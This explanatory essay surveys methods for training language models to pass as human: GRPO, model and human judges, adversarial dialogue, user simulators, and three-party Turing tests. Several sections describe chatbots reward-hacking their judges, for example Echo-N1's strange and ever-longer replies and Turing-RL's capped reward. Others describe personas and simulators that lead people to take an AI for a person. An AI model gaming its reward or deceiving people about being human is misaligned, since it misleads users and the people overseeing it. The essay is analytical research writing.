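NizorBot's makers had brought people in earlier. They also scored their variants on kills, deaths and damage, but at certain points an expert watched a video and locked the groups of settings behind behaviour that looked human, so evolution could no longer change them. This is closer to the proposal, but the expert could identify which part of the behaviour looked right, so he resembles the experimenter who teaches Turing's child machine more than the interrogator. NizorBot came first in the public test with 57 votes,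 but it had finished behind MirrorBot at BotPrize in 2014.

### Making winning replies more likely

Reinforcement learning doesn't need a population, because a language model already varies its replies by picking each word at random according to a list of probabilities. Suppose a model greets people with "hey" 20 per cent of the time and "Hello! How can I assist you today?" 80 per cent of the time. Judges take the first for human 60 per cent of the time and the second 10 per cent. The model's judged-human rate is 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1, or 20 per cent. If training raises the share of "hey" to 30 per cent, the rate rises to 25 per cent without the model learning a new greeting.

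In symbols, π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives reply y in conversation x, and r(y) is the reward, 1 for "human" and 0 for "machine". The average reward J is the sum of π(y | x) × r(y) over every possible reply. Nobody can compute this sum, because there are far too many replies and each would need a verdict. The policy-gradient formula gives the direction in which J rises fastest as an average over replies that the model actually writes:

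∇J = E[ r(y) × ∇ log π(y | x) ]

E stands for the average, and ∇ log π(y | x) is the change in the model's weights that most increases the probability of reply y. The model writes a reply, the judge gives a verdict, and the trainer shifts the weights to make that reply more likely, by an amount proportional to the reward. The verdict enters the formula only through the reward r, so the trainer doesn't have to know the judge's reasons.

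With rewards of 1 and 0, a failed reply changes nothing. Subtracting a typical reward from r leaves the average direction the same, but now a worse-than-typical reply becomes less likely. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a simple way to find the typical reward, called group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes several replies to the same message, and the average reward of that group serves as the comparison. Each reply's *advantage* is

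Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) ÷ standard deviation

Suppose the model writes four replies and the judge takes one for human. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, their mean is 0.25 and their standard deviation is 0.433. The successful reply has an advantage of 0.75 ÷ 0.433, or +1.73, and each of the others has −0.58. Training then makes every word of the first reply more likely in that place, and every word of the other three less likely. (This follows *Klear-Reasoner* (2025), where the formula for the standard deviation divides by the size of the group. Dividing by one less gives +1.5 and −0.5.)

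GRPO also limits how far one round can move the model. Once a word's probability has changed by a set proportion, 20 per cent in Wang and colleagues' training, pushing it further in the same direction does not improve the training objective. GRPO also penalises drift from an earlier version of the model.

Dividing by the standard deviation also gives extra weight to questions that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). In a group of 64, the size used for DeepSeekMath, a single success has an advantage of about +7.9. A rare success in mathematics is probably a good answer, but with human judges it may come from a judge who wasn't paying attention.

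### When every reply fails

If the judges identify all four replies as a bot's, or all four pass as human, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is 0 and the weights don't change. Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, give the probability of such a group as pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ, where p is the success rate and G is the group size. A bot with a judged-human rate of 2 per cent would waste 92 per cent of its groups of four, so the trainer would need about 50 verdicts to get one group that changes the weights. At 50 per cent, it would waste only one group in eight.

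Nie and colleagues used ordinary GRPO to train a model on school mathematics, with answers in groups of four. In one logged run, 69 per cent of the groups were wasted, and across seven runs accuracy rose only from 25.5 to 28.4 per cent. Accuracy reached 73.8 per cent when they instead gave every correct answer +1 and every wrong answer −1, regardless of the rest of the group. Ordinary GRPO reached 81.7 per cent with groups of eight. They found that the fixed rewards helped most with models that were moderately weak but already had some minimal ability. A bot that never passes as human would receive only −1 under this scheme, so it would learn only what to avoid.

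*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, describes how an improving model gets every sampled answer right on more and more questions, which then stop contributing to its training. A three-party Turing test doesn't have this problem, because the target is 50 per cent and groups at that level usually contain a mix of verdicts. But if judges can't tell the model from a person, their verdicts are random and GRPO will keep turning them into full-sized updates, so the trainer has to notice when it is time to stop.

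Training of this kind may also add few new abilities. In DeepSeekMath's tests, reinforcement learning made the model's most frequent answer right more often, but did not raise the chance that at least one of many attempts was right. Strengthening existing abilities could be enough for passing as human, since a language model has already been trained on a great deal of human conversation, but it is less promising if the goal is intelligence.

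### The price in verdicts

Wang and colleagues used 4,174 points in saved chats, sampled four replies at each and went through the set three times, which comes to about 50,000 verdicts. They got these from a model judge, which is much cheaper, but their test on people gives a price for comparison. It cost about 80 cents per judgement, so human verdicts for the whole run would have cost about $40,000. That is within reach of a small company, and far below the breeder's $208,000 for one generation. (Mathematical training can be much hungrier. DeepSeekMath's set of about 144,000 questions, with 64 answers to each, needs 9.2 million scores for a single pass.)

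The saving depends on judging single replies in saved conversations. In a live chat, the person sees only one reply at each turn, and the trainer can't undo it to test another. Training on live chats therefore means comparing whole conversations with different people. If three of the four judges are suspicious and one is trusting, the bot that talked to the trusting judge may get the +1.73 even if its replies were no better.

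Verdicts also become outdated, because each update changes the model they were about. *DeepSeekMath* compares training on fresh answers from the current model with training on answers from the starting model. The two did about equally well at first, but later training on fresh answers was clearly better. A trainer therefore can't collect 50,000 verdicts once and keep using them.

### Which line gave it away

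Suppose a bot writes twenty lines in a conversation. Nineteen sound natural, but one gives the exact population of Norway, and the judge says "machine". The basic form of GRPO gives every word the model produced the same advantage, so training makes the nineteen natural lines less likely too. In a conversation that passes, an awkward line that the judge forgave gets the same credit as the good ones.

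Training over many conversations gradually separates the lines that gave the AI away from the harmless ones. Harmless lines appear in both successes and failures, so their updates roughly cancel, while a real giveaway appears mostly in failures, so training makes it less likely. This is slow because a verdict carries at most one bit of information, and identifying one line among twenty takes more than four bits. Longer conversations make it slower, since they contain more possible giveaways but still produce only one verdict.

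DeepSeekMath scored each step of a mathematical solution and credited each word with the scores of the steps that came after it, which worked better than giving one score at the end. A judge could similarly mark the line that decided the verdict, as the expert did with NizorBot's settings. People aren't always right about what convinced them, but even an unreliable mark helps narrow down which lines mattered. Asking for a verdict after every line would yield more data, but it would spoil the conversation because the judge would start interrogating his partner.

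Another approach does without the judge. In *Ensemble-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning for Chatbots*, Cuayáhuitl, Lee and colleagues (2019) took conversations between people and rewarded their chatbot for choosing the reply the person actually gave, and penalized it for choosing one picked at random from the data. Every reply gets its own score, so there is no need to work out which lines led to a verdict on the whole conversation. But people wrote the random replies too, and those replies are usually wrong because they have nothing to do with the conversation. A bot trained this way learns to stay on the subject, which is only part of passing as human.

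### Ratings, survival times and choices

Instead of giving a yes or no, a judge can also rate how human the partner seemed. If the judge would say "human" whenever the rating was above a certain point, a yes-or-no verdict records only which side of that point the rating fell on. *Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* (2026) reports a related result, with one model judging whether another's answers were its own. In two of four subjects, the trained model learned more from a graded reward than from a mark for right or wrong, because the graded reward gave credit for partly correct answers. Human ratings have the drawback that one judge's 6 out of 10 may be another's 8.

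Choices between two bots avoid that, because the judge only has to say which seemed more human. The Bradley-Terry model turns such choices into a scale by giving each bot a strength s, so that the probability that A beats B is

s(A) ÷ [s(A) + s(B)]

A bot of strength 3 beats a bot of strength 1 three times in four. The model can also compare bots that never competed directly. If A beats B 60 per cent of the time and B beats C 60 per cent of the time, A should beat C about 69 per cent of the time.

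The table gives the total number of conversations needed to tell two bots apart, by the same standard as before. With real judges, the totals would be higher, because the figures for ratings assume that ratings are exactly normally distributed, and those for choices assume that the Bradley-Terry model holds exactly and that the judge talks to both bots.

| What the judge gives | 50% against 55% | 2% against 3% |
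|---|---|---|
| Verdict of human or machine | 3,120 | 7,600 |
| Rating | 2,000 | 1,050 |
| Choice between the two bots | 1,570 | 370 |

The finer signals help a great deal with bad bots, where the verdict is weakest, and a little with good ones. It would probably make sense to start training with choices between bots and add verdicts later. But a choice between two bots shows only which is better, and both may be very bad. Adding real people to the comparisons fixes this, since a bot with the same strength as the average person would meet the proposal's requirement. Turing's three-party test already compares a bot with a person in this way.

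Time until detection is a third option. *Spot The Bot* (2020), a method for evaluating chatbots, combines pairwise comparisons with survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live. It measures how many exchanges of messages pass before an annotator spots the bot. A bot that annotators labelled "human" or "unsure" counts as having survived so far. If annotators always catch two bots, one after two exchanges and the other after nine, both score zero on verdicts alone, but survival time ranks the second bot higher.

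Counting how many exchanges a bot lasts before someone accuses it of being a machine works less well with strangers online. When someone leaves after six exchanges without making that accusation, the analyst can record that the bot lasted at least six. This is valid only if people leave for reasons unrelated to the bot, and many will leave because they have guessed what it is.

### What a forum yields without asking

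All these signals depend on someone who has agreed to judge. The online form of the proposal is meant to do without such judges. Forum users do react to posts without being asked, but none of their reactions is a verdict on whether the poster is human.

A reply shows only that somebody found a post worth answering, and the chatbot MGonz got many replies by being rude. The lack of a reply is even weaker evidence of whether a post seemed human, since many posts by real people get none.

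A post's upvotes depend on whether readers liked it, how early it appeared, and how many people saw it. Readers may upvote a useful summary they know a bot wrote, or downvote a person for an unpopular opinion. A bot trained on upvotes would therefore learn to be popular rather than to pass as human. The engagement and thumbs-up rewards that companies use in their products have the same problem.

Accusations of being a bot are the closest signal to a Turing test verdict, because they are about whether an account is human. But hardly anyone posts to say that a stranger is human, so the signal is almost all negative. People also call each other bots as an insult in political arguments, so a trainer who penalised accusations might teach the program to avoid politics. One way to interpret the accusation rate would be to have people run some accounts in the same threads and compare how often human-run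 and program-run accounts are accused. This is Turing's original comparison of two error rates, and it would also show how many accusations are made against real people.

Even a good reaction would be awkward to train on, because GRPO compares several replies to the same message. A bot that posted four versions of one comment in a thread would reveal that it was a bot.

Forums are more useful as a source of human writing. Wang and colleagues took archived Reddit threads, hid a user's last comment, had their model write a replacement, and asked the judge which of the two comments the user had written.

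## Replacing the human judge with a model

Wang and colleagues could collect about 50,000 verdicts because their judge was another language model. In his 2012 essay *Creative Blocks*, David Deutsch argues that nobody can automate the Turing test without first knowing how to write an AGI program, since the judges "need to have the target ability themselves." If he is right, a model is useless as a judge until somebody has that knowledge.

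### Deutsch's objection

Deutsch's argument against evolving an AGI has three premises. Evolution has to test so many variants that people can't judge them all, so a program must do it. The judge has to recognise the ability the breeder wants. And only something that has an ability can recognise it in others. Together these imply that the breeder needs a finished AGI before he can start breeding one.

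The third premise is false for many abilities. A computer can check a completed sudoku much faster than it can solve one, and many people who can't sing notice a wrong note. Deutsch could reply that conversation is different, because an interrogator who may ask anything has to think of good questions and understand answers nobody foresaw. That shows that a perfect judge would need something like general intelligence, but a trainer may manage with an imperfect one.

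In the online discussion of the essay, the commenter who argued that a fitness measure only has to carry some information gave the halting problem as an example. Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine whether every other program will eventually stop. Someone could still breed programs that guess. If a program stops within a thousand steps, the guessers that predicted it would run forever were wrong, and if it is still running, they are slightly more likely to be right. The commenter also imagined the guessers competing and getting better at tricking one another.

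Trainers also know where each text came from, so they can label it as human or machine even if they can't say what makes a reply human.

### Robots that passed as other robots

The clearest demonstration that a judge can lack the ability it judges comes from robotics. *Turing learning* (Li, Gauci and Groß, 2016) used small wheeled robots, most of them simulated. Four numbers controlled each robot, setting the speeds of its left and right wheels when it saw another robot and when it didn't. A robot reversed in a circle when it saw no other robot and spun on the spot when it saw one. This is enough to make a scattered group gather into a cluster.

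The experimenters put a replica among ten of these robots and bred two populations of 100 programs each. Each program in the first population, called a model, supplied rules for the replica to follow. Each program in the second, called a classifier, observed a robot's movements for ten seconds and labelled it genuine or counterfeit. A model's fitness was the share of classifiers it fooled. A classifier's fitness was the average of the share of genuine robots and the share of replicas that it labelled correctly.

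Each classifier was a neural network with only 46 adjustable numbers. It received a robot's speed and rate of turning, and its only output was a verdict on whether the robot was real or a replica. After 1,000 generations, the best models had recovered the hidden rule. Across 30 runs, their four numbers were off by between 0.01 and 0.07 on average, on a scale from −1 to 1. A more conventional method, which minimised the squared difference between the movements of the replica and the real robots, got the rule wrong. The experimenters proved that even the best possible solution under this method differs from the true rule.

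The classifiers learned quickly about behaviour they observed often. The robots had nothing in view 91 per cent of the time, and the models found the two numbers for that situation in about 50 generations, compared with about 200 for the other two. Li and colleagues also state that the models can't learn any feature of the behaviour that doesn't affect what the classifier observes.

The winning classifiers were also surprisingly inaccurate. When the experimenters tested them on 14,641 different rules, the top-ranked classifier of each generation usually scored between 62 and 80 per cent, although some other classifier in the population exceeded 95 per cent. By then the models had become very similar, so evolution favoured classifiers that could tell those models from the real thing. This was good enough for training, even if the classifiers failed on cruder imitations that no longer existed.

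This refutes the third premise as a general principle, but it is weak evidence about conversation. The rule had only four numbers, and in the main experiments the models started with the right form of rule and only had to fill in the values.

### Learning to reply from film subtitles

Ian Goodfellow and colleagues had independently published much the same idea for images in 2014, as generative adversarial networks. With images, the judge can pass back a correction for every pixel. This is harder with text, because a word can't be adjusted slightly the way a shade of grey can. *Adversarial Learning for Neural Dialogue Generation* (Li, Monroe and colleagues, 2017) avoided the problem by using reinforcement learning. The reward was the judge's estimated probability that a person wrote the reply.

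Their generator was first trained on a large collection of film subtitles. It took the last two lines of a conversation as input and produced the next one. The discriminator scored replies to the same two lines. In each round, the discriminator took five training steps on real and generated replies, and the generator took one step towards replies that the discriminator scored highly.

A model judge can also score far more replies than a person could. Suppose the previous line is "what's your name", the human reply is "I am John" and the generator writes "I don't know". A single low reward makes all three words less likely, although "I" was a good start. The researchers therefore had the generator complete each unfinished reply five times, which takes 100 completions for a 20-word reply, and used the judge's average score for the five versions as the reward at that point.

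Training on this reward alone broke down after a few hours. If the generator happened to get worse, the discriminator identified all its replies as machine-written, and every reward was low. Low rewards showed that the replies were bad but not what a good one looked like, and the generator was very unlikely to find one by chance. GRPO has the same problem when all the replies in a group fail. The remedy was to alternate the adversarial steps with ordinary training on the human replies.

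Jiwei Li and colleagues trained a separate model as a judge and measured how often it was wrong. An error rate of 50 per cent would mean it could not tell generated replies from human ones. The generator trained with word-by-word rewards fooled it 9.8 per cent of the time, compared with 8.0 per cent for one trained with a single reward per reply and 4.9 per cent for one that had only ordinary training and always chose the most likely word. Human raters were asked which of two replies was better, not whether a person had written it. They preferred the adversarial generator's replies to those of an earlier system in 62 per cent of comparisons and the earlier system's in 18 per cent, with the rest tied.

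The generator that fooled the model judge most often had no adversarial training. It picked each word at random according to its probability, and it succeeded 37 per cent of the time. One of its replies was "objects pick objects up objects objects objects objects". The judge had probably learned that machines write bland, predictable sentences, so incoherent replies like this one could pass as human.

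The experimenters had anticipated something like this. A judge that guesses at random will make any program look indistinguishable from a person, so they tested their judges on four tasks with known answers. Two tasks compared human replies with other human replies, or machine replies with other machine replies, so the judge should be right 50 per cent of the time. In the other two, the judge had to tell real replies from random lines or from the line that followed them in the script, and should be right every time. Their judge's accuracy was off by an average of 19 percentage points. They also checked whether a model could tell a generator's replies from human lines picked at random from other conversations. It could do this 95 per cent of the time for the adversarial generator, but only 68 per cent for the generator that picked words at random.

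*Towards an Automatic Turing Test*, which Ryan Lowe and colleagues published in the same year, instead trains a model to predict the ratings that people give to replies. This bases the judge's scores on human opinion, but people have to supply the ratings, and they may rate a reply highly for reasons unrelated to whether a person or a machine wrote it.

*An Adversarially-Learned Turing Test for Dialog Generation Models* (2021) goes back to labels based on where the text came from, and its main product is the judge. The judge is a version of GPT-2, an early language model, that gives each reply a score h. Training raises the probability that it picks the human reply over the machine's:

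e^h(human) ÷ [e^h(human) + e^h(machine)]

This is the Bradley-Terry formula, where a reply with score h has strength e^h. If the human reply scores 2 and the machine's scores 1, the judge picks the human reply 73 per cent of the time. Generators train to fool the judge while it is still training, so that it can learn from their tricks.

### Imitating particular users

Wang and colleagues' method, Turing-RL, trains user simulators. Developers could use these to test chatbots, and social scientists could use them to run experiments. The same skill could also help someone impersonate a real person. The researchers used chats from a public collection of people's conversations with AI assistants and forum posts from 14 Reddit communities. They kept about 1,280 users from each source and reserved 128 chat users and two whole Reddit communities for testing.

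For each user, the simulator gets a few earlier conversations and a short description of the user's habits, which another model wrote. It started as Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and first learned to reproduce real replies together with invented reasoning that could have led to them. Reinforcement learning with GRPO came next. The judge, a model about fifty times as large, saw the user's history, the current conversation and two replies in random order, one real and one generated. It gave a score s from 1, meaning that the real reply looked more like the user's, to 7, meaning that the generated one did. The reward was

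r = (min(s, 5) − 1) ÷ 6

A score of 1 gets a reward of 0, a score of 4 (no preference) gets 0.5, and scores of 5, 6 and 7 all get 0.67. The researchers capped the reward because an imitator that seems much more human than the actual human has probably found a weakness in the judge, which had happened in preliminary runs. With the cap, four replies that score 5, 6, 7 and 7 get equal rewards, so GRPO doesn't change the model. Without it, training would push the model away from the reply that scored 5 and towards those that scored 7. The cap is one point above the middle of the scale, so the model still gains a little by seeming slightly more human than the user. The researchers also penalised replies that were much longer or shorter than the real one, since the model could otherwise have used length as an easy way to raise its score.

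They compared this with two rewards based on the user's actual reply. For the similarity reward, a model scored how well the generated reply covered the content of the real one. The other reward was the average log-probability that the simulator gave to the words of the real reply after writing out some reasoning. Both treat one reply as the right answer, although the same person could have said many other things. In one of the paper's examples, the user changes the subject, which none of the models predicted.

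To check the results, the researchers used a different model judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6. It rated Turing-RL's replies as the most human-like on both chats and Reddit, with a wide margin on chats. The model trained with the similarity reward did barely better than the one trained only to copy replies. Turing-RL also matched the similarity-trained model at covering what the user had actually said, although it was not directly rewarded for this.

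One result is especially hard to reconcile with Deutsch's view. The researchers asked the large model that served as the training judge to write users' replies. It did little better than the small model had before training, because it was wordy, hedged a lot and sounded like an assistant. Yet training on its verdicts made the small model write more like a person than the large model did. Deutsch's defenders can point out that the judge always had a real person's reply to compare with, so some of the human ability came from the data.

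The results were worse in the test on 360 people. In each of ten trials, participants read a user's history and chose between the real reply and a generated one. Six people judged each case, which gave 600 choices for every combination of model and source. The table shows how often they picked the model's reply, with 95 per cent intervals.

| Training | Chats | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Copying real replies only | 0.49 ± 0.06 | 0.41 ± 0.05 |
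| Plus similarity reward | 0.50 ± 0.06 | 0.52 ± 0.05 |
| Plus Turing-RL reward | 0.57 ± 0.05 | 0.50 ± 0.05 |

On Reddit, Turing-RL and the similarity reward both brought the simulator up to chance, and the difference between them could easily be luck. On chats, people couldn't tell even the first model from the real users, so it already met the standard of indistinguishability. People chose Turing-RL's replies over the real ones more than half the time, which is impressive if the aim is to win verdicts, but is more often than they would choose an exact imitation.

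The statistical evidence is also modest. On chats, Turing-RL beat the copying model (p = 0.044) and the similarity reward (p = 0.022). On Reddit, it beat the copying model (p = 0.0095). A strict correction for four comparisons lowers the threshold to 0.0125, which only the Reddit result meets. Wang and colleagues treat the human study as support for broad trends. They also found that Sonnet 4.6 was usually at least as accurate as a majority vote of the human judges, so weak results with people may partly reflect poor judging. All these results concern single replies in saved conversations, where no judge could question the simulator.

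### A judge that the chatbot learned to fool

Wang and colleagues saw reward hacking early and limited it with a cap. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) describe a more severe case in *Echo-N1*. They were building a companion chatbot at NatureSelect and wanted it to talk less like a machine. Their human-likeness reward was 1 if the judge classified the reply as human-written and 0 otherwise. They first used an off-the-shelf language model as the judge, and the reward kept rising during training while the chatbot's replies became increasingly strange.

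They collected these replies and used them to test other models. The replies were trivial for people to identify, but GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet recognised only 12 to 32 per cent of them as machine-written. On an ordinary test set, the same three models got between 42 and 51 per cent right. Zhang and colleagues blame the way companies train such models to be helpful and harmless, which gives them little reason to learn what casual human writing looks like.

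To fix this, the researchers trained their own judge. One version saw only the reply and scored about 91 per cent on both the ordinary test and the strange replies. But when the researchers used it for training, the chatbot exploited it badly, writing sentences that sounded natural but didn't fit the conversation. The judge couldn't penalise a reply for ignoring a conversation it never saw, which is the same limit as in the robot experiment.

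The second version also took the conversation as input. Its training data included human conversations in which a model had rewritten the last reply, and pairs of conversations in which the user's final messages had been swapped, so that the replies no longer made sense. This judge scored 89 per cent on the ordinary test and only 31 per cent on the strange replies, yet Zhang and colleagues found this version usable for training. A judge's score on old tricks is weak evidence of how it will handle new ones, because training keeps pushing the chatbot towards whatever the current judge misses.

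The same thing happened with their other reward, which was for empathy. A judge called WorldPM, which gives each reply a single score, picked the better of two replies 98 per cent of the time on a test set. Their own judge, which writes out its reasoning and compares the reply with a reference answer, scored 93 per cent on a stricter count. The chatbot trained on WorldPM soon wrote longer and longer replies until it hit the maximum length, while training on the less accurate judge was steady. When WorldPM also compared replies with a reference answer, the problem appeared after about 4,000 training samples instead of about 3,000.

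Echo-N1 is weaker evidence that the remedy makes a chatbot pass as human. It reports no Turing test with people, and most of the model's gain on the human-likeness part of a public benchmark came before the judge was involved. Ordinary training on example conversations raised the score from 2.85 to 3.08, and reinforcement learning with both rewards then raised it to 3.12.

### How good model judges are

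The judges that Zhang and colleagues tested did no better than chance, while Sonnet 4.6 often outperformed people in Wang and colleagues' comparison. Two larger tests from 2026 help explain the difference.

*Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) tested models as judges on 557 pairs of five-minute conversations from a three-party Turing test by Jones and Bergen. Each model was asked which conversation in a pair was with the person. The best language model, Claude Opus 4.6, was right 77.9 per cent of the time and GPT-5.5 75.9 per cent, compared with 54.6 per cent for the original human interrogators. Older and smaller models did worse than people, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, at 39.9 per cent, tended to pick the AI.

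GPTZero, a commercial detector, scored highest, at 89.4 per cent. Hager and colleagues class it as a statistical tool that relies on how likely a language model would be to produce the words. It doesn't need to follow the conversation. DistilBERT, a small model that can classify text but can't hold a conversation, reached 78.5 per cent after training on some of the transcripts, slightly more than Opus 4.6 scored without such training. These results also contradict Deutsch's premise, at least for spotting the language models of a given year.

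But the comparison with people favors the model judges. The human judges had to think up questions while talking to two partners at once, whereas the model judges read the finished transcripts, including the humans' questions. The humans had therefore already done the harder half of an interrogator's job, which is the half that best fits Deutsch's argument. The top model judges were also newer than the AIs they were judging and may have seen similar text in training.

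With speech, the ranking was reversed, and people judged better than models. For *Human or Machine?*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) recorded short spoken conversations with nine AI systems and had 397 people judge the recordings in an online game. People were right 72.8 per cent of the time. Nine off-the-shelf models that can process audio averaged 45.3 per cent as judges, and the best of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 62.8 per cent. About two thirds of the test conversations were artificial, including some made with speech synthesis to sound like two people. Answering "machine" every time would therefore have scored 67 per cent, more than any of the nine judge models.

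Several of these models had a strong bias. GPT-4o's audio version labelled 96 per cent of the human conversations as human, but also 99 per cent of the synthesised ones. It would be nearly useless as a source of rewards for training a system that sounded like those, because about 97 per cent of groups of four would get four identical rewards, giving GRPO nothing to train on.

Again, a specialised judge did far better. The researchers had people rate the recordings on 18 qualities, such as rhythm, filler words, emotional tone and excessive agreement. They then trained a model to predict the ratings and a simple classifier to turn the predictions into a verdict. The classifier was right 96 per cent of the time, and 93 per cent on the synthesised conversations, although its training had included none of these. The same underlying model, trained more directly to give verdicts, was right only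 57 per cent of the time overall. The ratings also show which quality gave a machine away, so a trainer could use them to target the reward.

### What blind spots do to the model

A judge with an accuracy of 78 per cent can be an excellent trainer or a terrible one, depending on its errors. Suppose they are random, so that the judge reverses the correct verdict with probability ε, whatever the reply looks like. If an ideal judge would pass a program's replies at rate p, this judge passes them at rate

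p × (1 − ε) + (1 − p) × ε = ε + (1 − 2ε) × p

With ε at 0.22, every ten-point improvement in p raises the measured rate by 5.6 points. Better programs still score higher, and the trainer needs roughly three times as many verdicts to notice, which matters little when a model supplies them. This is the case that the commenter with the halting problem had in mind. (Below 50 per cent accuracy the slope turns negative, and training would make the program worse.)

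Model judges tend to make the same mistakes repeatedly, and training rewards the chatbot for exploiting them. Suppose 99 per cent of a chatbot's replies are ordinary, and both people and the model judge take these for human half the time. The other 1 per cent are odd replies that fool the model judge 95 per cent of the time and people 5 per cent. At the start, the judged-human rate is about 50 per cent with either kind of judge, and testing the model judge on the chatbot's replies would hardly reveal the flaw. Training then makes the odd replies more common because they receive more reward. The reward rises throughout, and once odd replies make up 90 per cent of the output, the model judge passes 90.5 per cent of all replies while people pass 9.5 per cent.

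Retraining the judge on the chatbot's latest replies closes such a gap, and the robot experiment and the subtitle experiment both did this continually. But the retrained judge may stop detecting older tricks, and the chatbot can then return to them. Wang and colleagues also checked their results with Sonnet 4.6, a judge that played no part in the training. This kind of check shows whether the chatbot has exploited one judge's quirks, but it won't reveal a weakness that both judges share, so they also needed people.

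A judge can also be too sensitive to things that people ignore. A chatbot trained against GPTZero would probably learn to choose less predictable words, whether or not anyone would notice. It might even learn to write like ELIZA. GPTZero was right only 59 per cent of the time when the AI was ELIZA, while Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 recognised ELIZA every time. Training would then reward the chatbot for writing less like a language model, even if it also wrote less like a person.

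Models and people share other blind spots. In Inverse Turing Bench, some AIs had instructions to play an introverted, nerdy student who knew internet culture. Hager and colleagues compared how often judges correctly identified the person when the AI had this persona and when it didn't.

| Judge | AI without persona | AI with persona |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.8% | 59.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 93.4% | 57.6% |
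| Human interrogators | 68.5% | 39.9% |

Training a chatbot on verdicts from Opus 4.6 would strongly reward a persona like this. If the goal is to pass as human, that would hardly count as reward hacking, because the persona works even better on people. An AI using it beat the real person 41 per cent of the time when Opus 4.6 was the judge and 60 per cent of the time when the judge was human.

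## What human judges go by when they take a language model for a person

The persona of an introverted student who knew internet culture first appeared in an experiment with human judges. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 only read the transcripts later. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reported two three-party tests, and the journal version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026), added a third. The 73 per cent figure for GPT-4.5 with a persona comes from the first two tests.

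### Five minutes with two strangers

Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology students at UC San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each played eight rounds, four as the judge and four as the human the judge had to identify. The judge had up to five minutes to question the person and the machine side by side, on a split screen that looked like a messaging app. Messages could be up to 300 characters long, and the machine's replies arrived after a delay that depended on their length. The judge then chose which one they thought was human, said how confident they were and gave a reason.

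Jones and Bergen gave the language models one of two prompts. In the minimal prompt, they told the model that it was in a Turing test and had to convince the judge that it was human, and they added useful facts, such as recent news and the psychology courses on offer. In the persona prompt, they also told it to play an introverted young person and use slang. They chose this persona after trying five prompts on seven models. They included ELIZA to check that the judges could catch a weak bot.

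| Machine | Students | Prolific | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, minimal prompt | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, minimal prompt | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, minimal prompt | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Judges took LLaMa, Meta's open model, for the human in 56 per cent of games overall, but the two groups of judges differed. Prolific judges chose it more often than the real person, while students chose it about half the time (45 per cent). With 108 student games, the students' figure has a margin of error of about nine points, so they may have had some ability to tell the model from the person.

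GPT-4o came last, at 21 per cent, but it was never given the persona in these experiments. Jones and Bergen report that in an earlier two-party test, judges took GPT-4o with a persona for human 77 per cent of the time. Its low score here therefore reflects the prompt and the format more than the model.

### More human than people

Judges took GPT-4.5 for the person in 73 per cent of games. Had they been unable to tell the two apart, the figure would have been about 50 per cent, so they were detecting a difference but drawing the wrong conclusion from it. Reversing every verdict would have correctly identified the person in 73 per cent of games, close to the 77 per cent that judges achieved against ELIZA. By this measure, GPT-4.5 was almost as distinguishable from people as ELIZA was.

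Jones and Bergen reply to this objection that people also differ from one another. If two people competed, the judges might well prefer one of them most of the time because of her personality or writing style. On their view, the test measures how well someone fits the judge's idea of a human, or fails to fit the judge's idea of an AI, and a machine can do that better than most people. The reply is reasonable, but the experiments never put two people against each other, so nobody knows how unusual a score of 73 per cent would be for a human. Jones and Bergen also suggest that people might have matched GPT-4.5 if told to play an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang, which would be cheap to test and very informative.

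Careless judging can't explain why judges took GPT-4.5 for a person more than half the time, because random guesses pull every rate towards 50 per cent. They could, however, have raised ELIZA's rate.

Rewarding a program for every "human" verdict will push its share of those verdicts past 50 per cent, towards a character that judges find more convincing than real people. Wang and colleagues capped their reward to limit this.

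### What the prompt supplies

The persona doubled the rate at which judges took GPT-4.5 for a person. A language model learns from text by all sorts of people and can write in many of their styles, but companies then train it to answer like a polite and thorough assistant. The minimal prompt gave GPT-4.5 the goal and the background facts but no description of how to behave, and it lost most of its games. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says the models can appear human-like but may be less able "to figure out what it would take to appear human-like."

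A newer model could devise a human persona when asked. For a three-party test in Finnish, Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, described the experiment to the language model and asked it to suggest a prompt. Its prompt described a Finn aged 18 to 35 who chats casually, leaves some sentences unfinished, forgets details and is sometimes sarcastic. It also included warnings against lists, balanced arguments and "continual friendly validation". The researchers added only an instruction to match the length of the human's answer.

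Thirty-six people finished the test, each acting as a judge and as the human in someone else's game. A judge typed a question, saw answers from another participant and from ChatGPT 5.2, picked the answer they thought was human and explained why. After at least three questions, the judge gave a final verdict, which was correct in 17 games (47 per cent), incorrect in 16 (44 per cent) and undecided in 3.

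Segersven and Henttonen had predicted that judges would beat chance, because Finnish is much rarer than English in training data and everyday spoken Finnish differs a lot from the written language. The judges did not do significantly better than chance, which counted as a pass for the model, but this is weak evidence that it was indistinguishable from a Finn. With 36 games, the gap of three percentage points between correct and incorrect verdicts has a margin of error of about 33 points, and a small sample makes it easier to pass by this criterion. The study also didn't include a simple chatbot such as ELIZA to check whether these judges could detect a machine at all.

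Jones and Bergen don't think needing a prompt undermines their result, since every program needs some kind of instructions and developers could train the same behaviour into the weights. If so, training a program on judges' verdicts would probably produce the same persona first.

### What judges ask

Turing's sample questions were about arithmetic, chess and poetry. Judges in the five-minute tests made small talk in 61 per cent of games and asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in half. They asked outright whether the other party was human in 19 per cent of games, and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent.

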